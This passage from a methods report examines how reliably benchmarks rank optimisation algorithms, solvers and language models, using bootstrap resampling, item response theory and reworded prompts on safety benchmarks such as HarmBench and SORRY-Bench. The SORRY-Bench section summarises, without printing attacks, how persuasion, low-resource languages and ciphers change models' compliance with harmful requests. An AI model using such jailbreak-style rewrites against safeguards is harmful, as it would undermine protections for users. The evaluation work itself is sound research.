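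Other researchers have assumed that the instance doesn't matter. Vermetten, Bäck and Wang (2020), in *Towards Dynamic Algorithm Selection for Numerical Black-Box Optimization*, analysed the published results of 182 algorithms from BBOB competitions and workshops. The 2009 competition called for three runs on each of five instances, and the 2010 competition for one run on each of 15. The three researchers mentioned the debate over instances but set it aside and pooled the runs.

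The two-level variance formula shows how much this assumption matters. Both designs have 15 runs, so they give equally precise averages if instances make no difference. If results vary as much between instances as between runs on the same instance, the variance of the average is twice as high under the 2009 design. Comparing an algorithm from 2009 with one from 2010 would then mean comparing averages of unequal precision.

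A set of random instances can also have a pattern. When Long and colleagues averaged the 500 instances of each function, points near the centre of the box had better values than points near the walls for most functions. An algorithm that starts near the centre therefore has an advantage on average, although no single instance reveals where the minimum is. Vermetten, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *MA-BBOB*, built a generator that blends several BBOB functions into new ones and places the minimum anywhere in the box. They accepted that this could push interesting parts of a function outside the box.

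They also used the generator to test algorithm selectors, which are programs that predict the best algorithm for a problem from its landscape features. Developers often train a selector on some instances of the 24 BBOB functions and test it on other instances of the same functions. Vermetten and colleagues warn that this is likely to overestimate the selector's performance because the instances are so similar. When they trained a selector on the BBOB functions and tested it on 1,000 blended functions, it did poorly. A result that holds on new instances of the same problems can therefore still fail on new problems.

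### Instances without walls

Problems defined on strings of zeros and ones have no search boundaries to complicate the comparison, because flipping certain bits or reordering them always produces another valid string. Doerr, Ye and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Discrete Optimization Heuristics with IOHprofiler*, used both transformations to make instances of 23 problems, and also rescaled and offset the objective values. They ran twelve algorithms on four sizes of each problem, first 11 times on the original instance and then once on each of 11 instances, for a total of 12,144 runs in each set.

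The goal in OneMax, one of the problems, is to find the string with the most ones. With 625 bits, eleven of the algorithms performed the same in both sets of runs. The exception was a textbook genetic algorithm, which makes new strings by combining pairs of old ones. In a closer look at 64-bit strings, it did much better on the original problem than on the instances with rearranged bits.

On OneMax, the new values must have caused the change in this algorithm's performance, because rearranging the bits leaves the number of ones unchanged. The algorithm picks parents in proportion to their scores, so a string with 60 ones is normally twice as likely to be picked as one with 30. If the instance adds 1,000 to every score, the two are almost equally likely to be picked, and the algorithm loses most of its ability to favour good strings. It was by far the slowest of the twelve algorithms to solve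 OneMax, so the change probably didn't affect its rank.

The order of the bits matters more on LeadingOnes, where the score is the number of ones before the first zero. One of the twelve algorithms goes through the string from left to right, flipping one bit at a time and keeping each change that doesn't lower the score. This order is ideal for the original version of LeadingOnes, which the algorithm can solve in about one pass, but the algorithm loses this advantage when the bits are rearranged. On a benchmark with only the original version, it would do well because its design happens to match the layout of the problem.

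### How far instances agree on a ranking

Researchers can test rankings directly by making a separate ranking from each instance and measuring how well the rankings agree. Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *AdaEva* for optimisation algorithms written by language models. In such projects, a model proposes many candidate algorithms, and a program tests each one on a set of instances and keeps the best. Testing is expensive, so the team wanted to know how many instances each candidate needs.

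They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which extends the comparison of two rankings to any number of them. Suppose m instances each rank n candidates. Add up each candidate's ranks, and let S be the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their mean. Without ties,

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

W is 1 if all the rankings are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. For example, if the rankings of four candidates on three instances are ABCD, BACD and ABDC, the rank totals for A, B, C and D are 4, 5, 10 and 11, so S is 37 and W is 0.82.

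Nguyen and colleagues calculated W for an initial set of candidates on four kinds of problem. The last column gives the standard deviation of the candidates' average scores as a percentage of their mean.

| Problem | Instances | W | Spread of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin packing | 25 | 1.00 | 34% |
| BBOB | 72 | 0.66 | 68% |
| Flow-shop scheduling | 64 | 0.61 | 0.9% |
| Travelling salesperson | 64 | 0.03 | 0.01% |

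The BBOB figure is weak evidence about whether rankings agree across versions of the same function. The 72 instances were three versions of each of the 24 functions, and W depends on the average correlation over all 2,556 pairs of instances. Only 72 of those pairs, less than 3%, contain two versions of the same function, so W would barely change whether the versions of each function agreed perfectly or not at all. The figure therefore mostly measures agreement between different functions, which in a safety evaluation corresponds to changing the items rather than their wording.

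The result is still useful as a measure of agreement between different problems. A W of 0.66 over 72 instances corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.65 between two instances. If the disagreements average out like independent errors, the average ranks from two separate sets of ten instances would correlate at about 0.95. These figures apply only to candidates that differ as much as these did. The candidates had not yet gone through any selection, and rankings of only the best few would probably agree much less.

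In the other three rows, the instances all came from one random generator per problem. Each bin-packing instance was a sequence of 5,000 items, long enough for most of the random variation to average out within the instance, so one instance was enough to rank the candidates. On the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest tour through 100 cities, rankings from different instances hardly agreed. Unrelated rankings would give an average W of 1/64, or about 0.016, and the measured value was only slightly higher. But the candidates' average scores differed by about a hundredth of a percent, so it made little difference which one came first.

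Flow-shop scheduling is the problem of ordering jobs that pass through several machines. The candidates for this problem also had similar averages, yet their rankings were fairly similar across instances. The schedules took much longer on some instances than on others, but this affected all the candidates and cancelled out when they were ranked separately on each instance. Small differences between candidates can give a stable ranking if they favour the same candidates on most instances.

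Nguyen and colleagues then used racing, a method in which the number of instances depends on the results. All candidates run on five instances, and then on one more at a time. After each round, a statistical test removes those that are clearly worse. Candidates ran on an average of 7 instances for bin packing, 12 for the travelling salesperson problem, 19 for flow-shop scheduling and 23 for BBOB. Testing every candidate on a single instance worked well for bin packing but badly for BBOB, where it led to a final score of 0.20, compared with more than 0.33 for every other method.

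Safety testers could race models in the same way and spend most of their items on the close comparisons. But they would need a much larger first round, because a model that fails on 5% of items has a 77% chance of showing no failures in the first five.

### Too few runs on the same instance

A ranking can change even on a single instance, because the algorithms are random. *Analyzing the Impact of Undersampling on the Benchmarking and Configuration of Evolutionary Algorithms* (Vermetten, Wang and colleagues, 2022) isolated this effect by using only the first instance of each BBOB function, in five dimensions. For each function, the researchers ran 33 good configurations of CMA-ES, with different modules and settings, 200 times each. They treated each configuration's average over those runs as its true performance.

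Next, they simulated smaller experiments by redrawing between 2 and 50 of the recorded runs for each configuration, picking the configuration with the best average, and checking how good it really was. They repeated this 5,000 times for each function and sample size. With 15 runs, the number the BBOB platform recommends, the chosen configuration could be clearly worse than the true best. Even with 50 runs, the loss was 10% or more on some functions.

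Rare but very bad runs explain part of this. On one function, every configuration had a small share of them. A configuration whose sample happened to contain none looked much better than it was, and with 33 configurations to choose from, the winner was often one of these. Safety rankings are open to the same error when failures are rare. If many models have similar failure rates, the top model is likely to be there partly by luck, and its score will probably get worse in a second test.

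Statistical tests reduced the number of wrong decisions but did not eliminate them. Vermetten and colleagues compared pairs of configurations using 15 runs each, and counted how often a test at the 5% level favoured the one with the worse true average. On one function, both the t-test and the Wilcoxon rank-sum test favoured the worse configuration more than 5% of the time, even for some pairs whose averages differed by as much as 60%. The t-test gave fewer wrong results but was more often inconclusive. The rank-sum test can also mislead because it compares how often each configuration gives the better run, rather than their averages. A configuration that usually wins can still have the worse average if it sometimes fails badly.

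The number of runs needed depends on the algorithm and the function, so a fixed number is wasteful in some cases and too small in others. *Learning to Assess the Reliability of Number-of-Runs Estimation in Stochastic Optimization* (Gjorgjieva, Tuba and Eftimov, 2026) describes an earlier rule for deciding when to stop. After each run, the rule removes outliers and measures the skewness, or asymmetry, of the remaining results. It stops when the skewness falls below a threshold between 0.05 and 0.20. The rule cut the number of runs by about half, but some of its estimates were off by 5% to 25%, and nobody could tell which ones until all the runs had finished.

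Gjorgjieva and colleagues tried to predict which estimates would be wrong. They used 132,000 runs, with 50 runs by each of 11 algorithms on 10 instances of each BBOB function in 20 dimensions. They trained separate classifiers for each combination of algorithm, outlier method and threshold. In 64 of the 132 combinations, at least one classifier identified more than 80% of the wrong estimates while staying reasonably accurate on the correct ones. The researchers attribute the shortfall to having only 240 cases per combination.

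The rule itself is also open to doubt, because symmetric results can still be widely spread, which makes their average imprecise. The researchers also judged the estimates against 50 runs, which Vermetten and colleagues had found to be too few on some functions.

The rule would not work for the yes-or-no labels of a safety test. If a model gives a harmful reply 5% of the time, the skewness of its results is about 4, and collecting more replies will not lower it. Removing outliers first would make things worse, because the interquartile-range method, one of the three the researchers used, deletes every harmful reply as an outlier when at least three quarters of the replies are safe.

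## Resampling recorded results: solver competitions and safety benchmarks

New harmful requests are harder to generate than random spheres, but the results of a finished evaluation give some indication of how other requests might have turned out. If a few items decide a model's place, a slightly different set of items would probably have changed it. The bootstrap uses the recorded results to estimate how often that would happen. A program draws items at random from the test, putting each one back before drawing the next, until it has as many as the original test. Some items then appear several times, and about 37% don't appear at all. The program recalculates every model's score and ranks the models again. It can repeat this thousands of times in seconds without collecting new replies.

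### Redrawing a competition

In *Competitions in AI*, written in 2016 and published in 2023, Fawcett, Vallati and colleagues applied the bootstrap to 17 tracks of three competitions. The SAT Competition compares solvers, programs that decide whether a logical formula can be made true. The International Planning Competition compares programs that find a sequence of actions leading to a goal, and the ImageNet challenge compares image-recognition systems.

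For each track, the team drew 10,000 bootstrap samples and used them to build a ranking in which entrants share a place unless the results clearly separate them:

1. Score and rank all the solvers in every sample, using the competition's own rules.
2. Take the solver that came first in the most samples as the winner.
3. For each of the other solvers, find the share of samples in which the winner did no better than that solver. This share serves as the p-value.
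4. Apply Holm's correction with an overall significance level of 5%. Any solver that the winner does not significantly beat shares first place with it.
5. Remove this group and repeat the procedure with the solvers that remain.

The main track of the 2016 SAT Competition had 29 solvers and 500 instances. The official winner came first in only 38% of the 10,000 samples, and 16 solvers came first at least once. Holm's correction for the winner's 28 comparisons starts at a threshold of 0.05/28, so the winner is significantly better than its weakest rival only if it fails to beat that rival in at most 17 samples. Under this test, 17 solvers tied for first place.

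At least one of those 17 never came first in any sample. A tie in this ranking means only that the test found no significant difference between a solver and the winner. Two solvers in the same group may still differ significantly from each other, because the procedure compares each of them only with the winner. Fawcett and colleagues accept this because they think letting a weaker solver share a place does less harm than pushing a good one down without evidence.

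The procedure can also reverse the official order. In the track for hand-crafted problems, the solver in 14th place joined the top group while the one in 13th place did not. This can happen if the solver in 13th place solves nearly the same instances as the winner. The difference between them then varies little from sample to sample, so even a small deficit is significant. A lower-scoring solver that succeeds on different instances may lose to the winner by more on average but still beat it in many samples.

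### Removing one instance

As a simpler check, Fawcett and colleagues also removed one instance at a time to see whether the official ranking changed. In the main SAT track, 164 of the 500 removals changed it, and 36 of those changed the order of the top three. In three of the image-recognition tracks, no removal changed the ranking.

The difference comes mostly from the gaps between entrants. If each instance is worth one point, removing one can change the gap between two solvers by at most a point, so it can affect only solvers that are level or one point apart. Two of the image tracks had the same task, locating objects in 1,000 categories of image, but one restricted entrants to the training data the organisers provided and the other allowed any data. In the restricted track, 423 removals changed the ranking, though never in the top ten, while no removal changed it in the open track.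 Both tracks had the same number of categories, but some of the open tracks had very few entrants, and a small field usually has wider gaps. Each "instance" in these tracks was a whole category, so its result was already an average over many images.

Passing this check is weak evidence that a ranking is stable. In Zhang's results on HarmBench, two or three requests separated Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Kimi K2.5, so removing any single request could not have reversed their order. Yet by the earlier calculation, their order would reverse on more than a third of new tests of the same size.

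A ranking can also fail the check badly and still have a secure winner. In the planning track that rewards speed, 150 of 280 removals changed the ranking, but the program YAHSP3 was still the clear winner in the bootstrap, with six programs tied for second place.

### What to redraw

The planning tracks contained 20 problems from each of 14 domains. Fawcett and colleagues resampled the problems within each domain so that every sample kept the same mix of domains. When they dropped this restriction, several programs changed order relative to the official ranking. Keeping the mix fixed is appropriate for a claim about new problems from the same 14 domains, but a claim about other domains would require resampling the domains.

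Safety testers face the same choice. They can resample requests within each type of harm, or resample whole types of harm if they want to know whether a ranking would hold for types they didn't test. If the test has several wordings of each request, they should resample all the wordings of a request together, because the results for those wordings are not independent.

*TraceDance* (2026) describes a system that builds tests for AI agents from records of real deployments. Its evaluation resampled 107 whole benchmarks 5,000 times, and Claude Opus 4.8 came first in 99.9% of the resamples. The other eight models fell into two groups of four, with no significant difference between neighbours within either group. Also resampling the instances inside each benchmark made the intervals only slightly wider.

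The intervals for the top two models' pass rates overlap, at 28.7% to 38.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 24.8% to 34.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But both models ran on the same benchmarks, so a paired comparison is more precise. It gives an interval of 1.7 to 6.6 percentage points for the difference.

### Ties and perfect scores

The ordinary bootstrap is unreliable for models that are nearly equal. Suppose two models are equal in the long run, but one happens to lead by one standard error of the difference. Each would be equally likely to come out ahead on a new test, but the recorded leader stays ahead in about 84% of bootstrap resamples, because they are drawn from results that include the accidental lead.

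Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, reduce this problem by drawing fewer tasks than the test contains. Smaller samples are noisier, so an accidental lead matters less. They drew 268 tasks at a time from the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In the example with two equal models, this smaller sample lowers the leader's share from 84% to about 77%, which is still well above one half. But when one model really is better, samples of 268 tasks reverse the order more often than a new test with 500 tasks would.

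Two of the 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified tied for the lead, each solving 79.2% of tasks. They came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the resamples, and the next entry came first in 26.4%. Xu and colleagues also calculated a range of plausible ranks for each entry and grouped entries whose ranges overlapped. The top group had 13 entries.

They also estimated how much luck had contributed to the leading score. In each resample, they measured how far the top entry's score exceeded its own score on the full test. They then averaged this excess and scaled it down to the noise level of 500 tasks, which gave 0.9 points. Seven of the 13 increases in the SWE-bench Verified record in 2025 were smaller than that. To check the method on 14 benchmarks, they used half the tasks to choose a leader and the other half to score it. The correction reduced the average error in the leader's score from 2.38 points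 to 0.73.

Perfect scores also cause a problem when safety results are resampled. A model that gives no harmful replies to 300 requests will give none in any resample. If a second model gives three, the bootstrap puts the first model ahead in 95% of resamples, level in 5%, and never behind. The Bayesian calculation in the section on statistical theory gave a 6% chance that the first model is less safe than the second. A tester should therefore not rely on the bootstrap alone when the leading models have few or no failures.

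Resampling can fail when samples are very small. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports an evaluation in which one model had results on only three prompts. Of 10,000 resamples, 417 contained none of the three and were unusable. The full ranking did not hold across resamples, and the paper recommends sorting models into "clearly reproducible", "clearly not" and "undetermined".

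Resampling questions also leaves everything else about a test unchanged. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) audited cybersecurity benchmarks by ranking models under each benchmark's original procedure and again under a standardised one. In 35 cases, a model moved by at least three places, and each move kept its direction in at least 97.7% of bootstrap samples. Bootstrapping the original results alone would not have revealed these moves.

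### Larger test sets

A larger test makes a ranking more stable, but separating close competitors may take far more problems than researchers usually collect. *Benchmarking Optimization Algorithms with Quality Profiles and Test Set Profiles* (Fasano, Piermarini and Roma, 2026) proposes a graph for judging whether a test set is adequate. A problem counts as solved if the solver has closed all but a fraction τ, the chosen tolerance, of the distance between the starting value and the best value that any solver found. The solver's quality profile, Q(τ), is the share of problems it solves at each τ. The proposed graph, called the test set profile, plots the variance of Q(τ) across bootstrap samples of the problems for every τ.

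At any fixed τ, each problem is either solved or unsolved, so if a solver succeeds on a share Q of the problems, the variance of that share among N redrawn problems is Q(1 − Q)/N, just as for a harmful-response rate. A solver that succeeds on half of 100 problems has a variance of 0.0025, and one that succeeds on 95 has a variance of about 0.0005. Fasano and colleagues interpret a high variance as a sign that the solver is less robust on that test set, but their graph mostly shows how close each solver's success rate is to one half. When they cut their set of artificial problems from 100 to 90 and then to 50, the variance rose, as the formula predicts. The graph doesn't show whether two solvers would swap ranks, because that also depends on how often they succeed on the same problems.

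In *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think*, Klüttermann, Rutinowski and colleagues (2026) measured changes in rank directly. They ran seven algorithms for anomaly detection (finding unusual records, such as fraudulent payments) on 690 datasets. They then built many benchmarks from the results, varying the datasets, the algorithms' settings, the random seeds and the measure of success. Five of the seven algorithms came first in more than 10% of these benchmarks. One of the remaining two came first once in 1,016 benchmarks, and the other never did.

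Their measure of rank instability is the standard deviation of each algorithm's rank across benchmarks, averaged over the algorithms. It was about 0.34 overall, and reducing it to about 0.2 took around 200 datasets. The ranks appear to be averages over the datasets in a benchmark, since whole-number ranks would have varied far more when first place changed among five algorithms.

The algorithms' average ranks ran from 3.37 to 4.88, so neighbours were about a quarter of a place apart on average, only slightly more than an instability of 0.2. If the variation is roughly normal, two neighbours this far apart would keep their order in about 70% of benchmarks at an instability of 0.34 and in about 80% at 0.2. Two hundred datasets are therefore enough to tell the best algorithms from the worst, but not to put every neighbouring pair in order. The choice of datasets and the algorithms' settings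 affected the rankings much more than the random seeds did, and adding datasets eventually stopped helping because the other sources of variation remained.

### Different test sets

The bootstrap can only resample problems that someone has already chosen. In *SELECTOR*, Cenikj, Lang and colleagues (2022) compared three optimisation algorithms on five established sets of problems. One set was the first five instances of each BBOB function, and the other four came from competitions between 2013 and 2017. They ran each algorithm 30 times on each of the 222 problems.

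Particle swarm optimisation was significantly better than the other two algorithms on BBOB and on the 2017 set. Differential evolution was best on the 2015 set, and the three did not differ significantly on the 2013 and 2014 sets. A researcher could therefore have presented either of two algorithms as the winner, or declared all three equal, by choosing the benchmark.

As a remedy, Cenikj and colleagues described each problem by 63 numerical features and selected a small set of problems that had little similarity to one another. They repeated the selection 30 times with different random seeds. With one version of the method, the difference between particle swarm optimisation and the variant of CMA-ES was statistically significant for 25 of the 30 sets, and the difference between particle swarm optimisation and differential evolution was significant for none.

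This consistency partly reflects how small the sets were and how much they overlapped. Each of the 30 sets had only 11 or 12 problems, so the tests could easily miss a real difference. On all 222 problems together, particle swarm optimisation was significantly better than differential evolution, but the tests on the small sets never detected this difference. Six problems were not close enough to any other to count as similar, so the method included them in every set. These six made up about half of each set, so some of the agreement between sets came from the problems they shared.

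### How few items can rank models by safety

Running every item of a large safety benchmark on every model is expensive, so researchers have also looked for small subsets that give the same ranking. In *Statistical Comparison of Algorithm Performance Through Instance Selection* (2021), Matricon, Anastacio and colleagues used this approach to identify the better of two solvers with about 95% accuracy in less than a third of the computing time of a full comparison.

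Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied a method from educational testing to six safety benchmarks. Item response theory starts from the fact that some questions tell a tester more than others. A request that every model refuses cannot help to rank them. The team used the two-parameter version, in which the probability that model m responds safely to item j is

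P = 1/(1 + exp(−a_j(θ_m − b_j)))

The number θ_m is the model's overall safety, called ability in the theory. The difficulty b_j is the ability at which a model has an even chance of responding safely. The discrimination a_j determines how sharply that chance rises with ability. For an item with a discrimination of 1, the chance rises from 27% for a model one unit below the difficulty to 73% for a model one unit above. With a discrimination of 3, it rises from 5% to 95%.

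An item's Fisher information, a_j²P(1 − P), measures how much the item reveals about a model's ability. It is largest for items with high discrimination on which the model's two possible outcomes are about equally likely. In the adaptive version, a program estimates the model's ability after each reply and chooses the unused item with the most information at that level, so different models get different items. Spagliardi and colleagues also built fixed subsets, the same for all models, which saved nearly as many items.

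To test the subsets, they set aside ten models at random, estimated the item parameters from the others, and compared the ten models' ranking on the subset with their ranking on the full benchmark. They repeated this 70 to 100 times for each benchmark. They measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, the ordinary correlation between two lists of ranks. The table gives the number of items the adaptive test needed to reach a correlation of 0.90, and the correlation for the same number of random items.

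| Benchmark | Models | All items | Adaptive items for 0.90 | Agreement with random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.73 |
| HarmBench | 77 | 400 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 77 | 100 | 20 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 77 | 1,000 | 51 | 0.78 |
| WMDP (biology) | 29 | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 29 | 11,435 | Not reached with 3,000 | 0.97 |

Choosing items adaptively helped a lot on AIR-Bench, where a few items separated the models much better than the rest. It made no difference on HarmBench. On SafetyBench it did worse than random selection, which reached 0.90 with about 556 items, while the adaptive test was still at 0.82 after 3,000. The method assumes that safety is a single quality, but the team notes that a model may resist direct requests and still be vulnerable to other attacks. This could explain the poor result on SafetyBench, which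 covers seven categories of safety, though the team did not test this.

Two rankings with a correlation of 0.90 can still differ considerably. If all ten models swapped places with a neighbour, the correlation would still be 0.94. If the safest model fell to fourth place and the three behind it each moved up, it would be 0.93. A developer could use such a subset to tell roughly where a new model stands, but not to decide which of two leading models is safer.

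Six items also cannot show which of AIR-Bench's 314 risk categories a model handles badly. A short, fixed list of public prompts is easy to train on, deliberately or by accident. And the agreement holds only for one scoring rule, which counts a reply as safe if the judge gives it the highest safety rating. In tests of small language models, *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) found that ranks on HarmBench and AIR-Bench changed considerably depending on how ambiguous verdicts were treated, while ranks on SimpleSafetyTests were fairly stable.

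### Crowding near the top

On HarmBench, 19 of the 77 models had safety scores between 0.95 and 1.00. A test of 400 items has only 21 possible scores in that range, so if the models were spread evenly, neighbors in the ranking would differ by about one request. The score of a model that responds safely 97.5% of the time has a standard error of about three requests, so the order within this group is mostly luck.

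Scores are even more crowded on the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, where 67 of the 77 models scored above 0.95. With 1,000 items, only 50 different scores above 0.95 are possible, so some of those models must be tied.

Small subsets make the crowding worse. A model that responds harmfully to 2.5% of requests has a 65% chance of giving no harmful replies to 17 random requests. If the 19 leading models on HarmBench were spread evenly between 0.95 and 1.00, about 13 of them would have a perfect score on a subset of that size. The agreement with the full ranking could still be above 0.90, because ten models drawn at random from the 77 include only two or three of these leading models on average, and the rest are further apart and much easier to rank.

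Spagliardi and colleagues argue that ability estimates can distinguish models whose raw scores are nearly equal. On the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, the 67 leading models had abilities from 1.19 to 6.06. Much of this spread comes from the ability scale, which stretches differences near the top. If every item had a discrimination of 1 and the same difficulty, ability would depend only on the logarithm of the odds of a safe reply. The difference between one and four harmful replies in 1,000 would then be about 1.4 units, while the difference between 400 and 450 would be only 0.2. The differences near the top still rest on a handful of replies. Fisher information also approaches zero as the probability of a safe reply approaches 1, so these ability estimates are the least certain.

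The method gives more weight to failures on items with high discrimination, so two models with the same number of harmful replies can receive different ability estimates. That might be a good way to break ties, but the team measured agreement against the raw scores on the full benchmark, which cannot show whether the method orders tied models correctly. Testing this would require new items hard enough that the leading models fail more of them.

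### Subsets that overlap with the full test

A subset's ranking agrees with the full test's ranking partly because the full test contains the subset. Suppose all the models were equally safe, so that their ranking was pure chance. The ranking from a random half of the items would still agree with the full ranking, with an average Kendall's tau of about 0.5, because half of the results behind the full ranking come from that subset. For a random 90% of the items, the average tau would be about 0.8.

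These values are a baseline for reports of stability. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) presents a knowledge test with 899 items and compares the order of its top ten models on random subsets with their order on all the items. Tau was 0.89 for half of the items, 0.93 for 70% and 0.97 for 90%. The models clearly differ, since 0.89 is far above the 0.5 expected for half of the items if they didn't. But tau would rise towards 1 as the subset grew even if the models didn't differ.

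The effect of the overlap is easy to calculate for two models. Let σ² be the variance of the difference between them on one item. The gap on a random subset of n items varies around the gap on all N items with variance

σ²/n − σ²/N

For n new items from the same source, the variance around the gap on the original N items is

σ²/n + σ²/N

The sign changes because a subset shares some of its sampling error with the full test, while the sampling error of new items is independent. The standard deviation for new items is 1.3 times that for a subset when n is a quarter of N, and 1.7 times when n is half of N. A subset that includes every item agrees perfectly with the full test, however much the results would differ on new items.

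We can try this on the results in *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), a benchmark in which models act as content moderators and decide whether a text is harmful enough to flag. Hu took about 200 items from each of seven existing safety benchmarks, half harmful and half harmless, and ranked five models by macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that weights performance on harmful and harmless items equally. Gemma-2-9B led with 0.824, followed by Qwen2.5-7B (0.793), Mistral-7B (0.733), OLMo-2-7B (0.639) and Llama-3.1-8B (0.443).

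Hu then drew smaller sets of items at random, 200 times for each size. With 50 items per benchmark, or 350 in total, the five models ranked in the same order in 92% of draws. With 100 per benchmark, they ranked in the same order in every draw.

Gemma and Qwen are the closest pair, 0.03 apart, and the next gap is twice as large. If nearly all the changes in order came from that pair, and if macro-F1 behaves roughly like an average over items, the two variance formulas give an estimate for new items.

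| Items per benchmark | Same order when drawn from the 200 | Same order with new items (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 92% | 86% |
| 100 | 100% | 92% |
| 200 | 100% | 96% |

Even after this correction, the ranking holds up well because the models' scores are far apart, not because of any special quality of the items. Five models with scores as close as those at the top of HarmBench would have changed order in most draws.

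Overlap explains little of the agreement that Spagliardi and colleagues found with their smallest subsets. Seventeen items are only 4% of HarmBench, and six are 0.1% of AIR-Bench. It matters more for SimpleSafetyTests, where the subset had a fifth of the items. It also affects the anomaly detection study by Klüttermann and colleagues, because two random sets of 200 datasets out of 690 have about 58 in common. Rankings on entirely new datasets would therefore vary somewhat more than they did in that study.

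Testers can avoid overlap by splitting a benchmark into two halves with no items in common, as Xu and colleagues did to check their correction. Comparing the models' rankings on the two halves shows how well separate tests agree, but it understates the agreement between full-length tests because each half is shorter. If the models' scores on the two halves have a correlation of r, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts a correlation of 2r/(1 + r) between two full-length tests. For example, a correlation of 0.8 between halves implies about 0.89 between full-length tests.

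Even separate halves come from the same authors, who followed the same guidelines, so they can't show how the models would rank on requests written by someone else. In Hu's results, leaving out any one of the seven benchmarks did not change the overall order of the five models, but each of those rankings still used six of the same seven sources. The ranking on a single source can be quite different. Half of the prompts in XSTest are harmless but sound dangerous, and the other half are similar prompts that really are harmful. Gemma, the overall leader, made errors on 17% of items there and came third, behind Qwen with 10.5% and OLMo, which was fourth overall, with 12.5%.

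## Controlled rewording of prompts

Resampling can only reuse existing prompts. To find out how models would rank if the same requests were worded differently, researchers have to write new versions and collect new replies. Each new version must ask for the same thing as the original, or a different harmful-response rate may be due to a change in the request rather than its wording.

### How researchers make variants and check them

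A language model usually does the rewriting. It may swap words for synonyms, rearrange the sentence, change the tone or layout, or add a fact that should make no difference. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), a study of why models refuse harmless requests, sorts rewrites into three levels. Level 1 rewrites keep every entity, event and action in the original, level 2 rewrites may drop one, and level 3 rewrites may drop any number. Only level 1 rewrites are wording variants, because dropping an element can change what is being asked. For example, "write an email asking bank customers for their passwords" becomes an ordinary office task if the passwords are removed.

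Some researchers check rewrites with automatic filters. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) describes a set of about 10,000 prompts, with five rewrites of each original harmless request. Each rewrite had to differ enough from the original in its characters, and its combined risk score from three classifiers had to fall in a middle range. Filters like these take little work to run but can miss a small, important change. For example, any measure of overlap would rate "How do I switch off the alarm in my house?" as nearly identical to the same question about "her house."

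About 8% of the paraphrases by Zhou and colleagues failed their check for intent, which could be enough to change a close ranking. If a model complies with 55 of 370 requests, and 8% of those 55 become harmless when reworded, its count falls to 50 or 51 even though its behaviour is the same. In the original wording, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash differed by a single request.

### Synonyms and sentence structure

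Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, tested 23 models on three benchmarks, each in its original wording and two rewritten versions. The benchmarks mainly test ability. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, SQuAD asks for answers from Wikipedia passages, and AMEGA asks for free-form answers about medical cases.

For the first version, Llama 3.3 70B replaced words with synonyms. For the second, a parser identified the parts of each sentence, fixed rules determined which changes were possible, and Llama made one of them. For example, Llama could change a sentence from active to passive only if it had a subject other than "it", a direct object, and a main verb other than "have".

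| | MMLU | SQuAD | AMEGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Over 14,000 | 1,000 | 135 |
| Average loss, synonyms | 7.7 points | 3.4 points | 1.3 of 50 points |
| Average loss, sentence structure | 1.6 points | 2.7 points | 0.5 of 50 points |
| Tau with original ranking, synonyms | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Tau with original ranking, sentence structure | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Replacing words with synonyms lowered MMLU scores the most but hardly changed the ranking. Nineteen of the 23 models lost between 7.0 and 10.2 points, and the other four already had the lowest scores. The 23 models form 253 pairs, so a tau of 0.98 means that two or three pairs changed order, and a tau of 0.87 means that about 16 did. When the sentence structure changed on SQuAD, GPT-OSS-120b rose from 14th to 9th.

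Kostić and colleagues conclude that rankings are fragile on complex tasks. The number of questions may also explain the difference. Rewording raises a model's score on some questions and lowers it on others, and these effects average out much better over 14,000 questions than over 135. In addition, 13 of the models had original AMEGA scores within four points of each other.

The rewriting sometimes failed. The researchers told Llama to preserve the meaning and keep technical terms, but in one MMLU question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, it changed the correct answer from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities", which is not the name of Maslow's theory. A model that gets this question wrong may still know the theory, so part of the 7.7-point loss probably comes from faulty rewrites.

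Larger models lost more points on MMLU, which the researchers interpret as a sign that they are less robust there. But a model that scores close to 25%, the level expected from guessing among four options, has few points to lose. Llama 3.3 70B lost 9.3 of the 55 points it had above that level, or 17%, while Llama 3.2 3B lost 7.0 of 33, or 21%. By this measure, the larger model was slightly more robust.

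These results only partly carry over to safety tests. Rewording an exam question nearly always lowers a model's score, but rewording a harmful request can make a model more or less likely to comply. Paraphrasing made DeepSeek-V3 comply less often in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues.

### Reworded harmful requests

For *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) rewrote each of 440 unsafe requests in 20 ways, giving 8,800 more prompts. They tested eight models on all of them and published how much each model's compliance changed for each kind of rewrite. These figures are enough to recalculate the rankings. The table compares each new ranking with the original, leaving out tied pairs.

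| Kind of rewrite | Versions | Tau with original ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Writing style, such as slang, misspellings or a question | 6 | 0.70 to 0.93 |
| Chinese and French | 2 | 0.85 and 0.93 |
| Persuasion, such as an appeal to logic or to an expert | 5 | About 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Malayalam, Marathi and Tamil | 3 | −0.41 to −0.11 |
| Codes and ciphers | 4 | Too many scores near zero |

The changes in writing style are the closest to simple rewording, and they left the ranking mostly unchanged. At most four of the 27 untied pairs changed order, and the models in each reversed pair had original rates no more than six percentage points apart.

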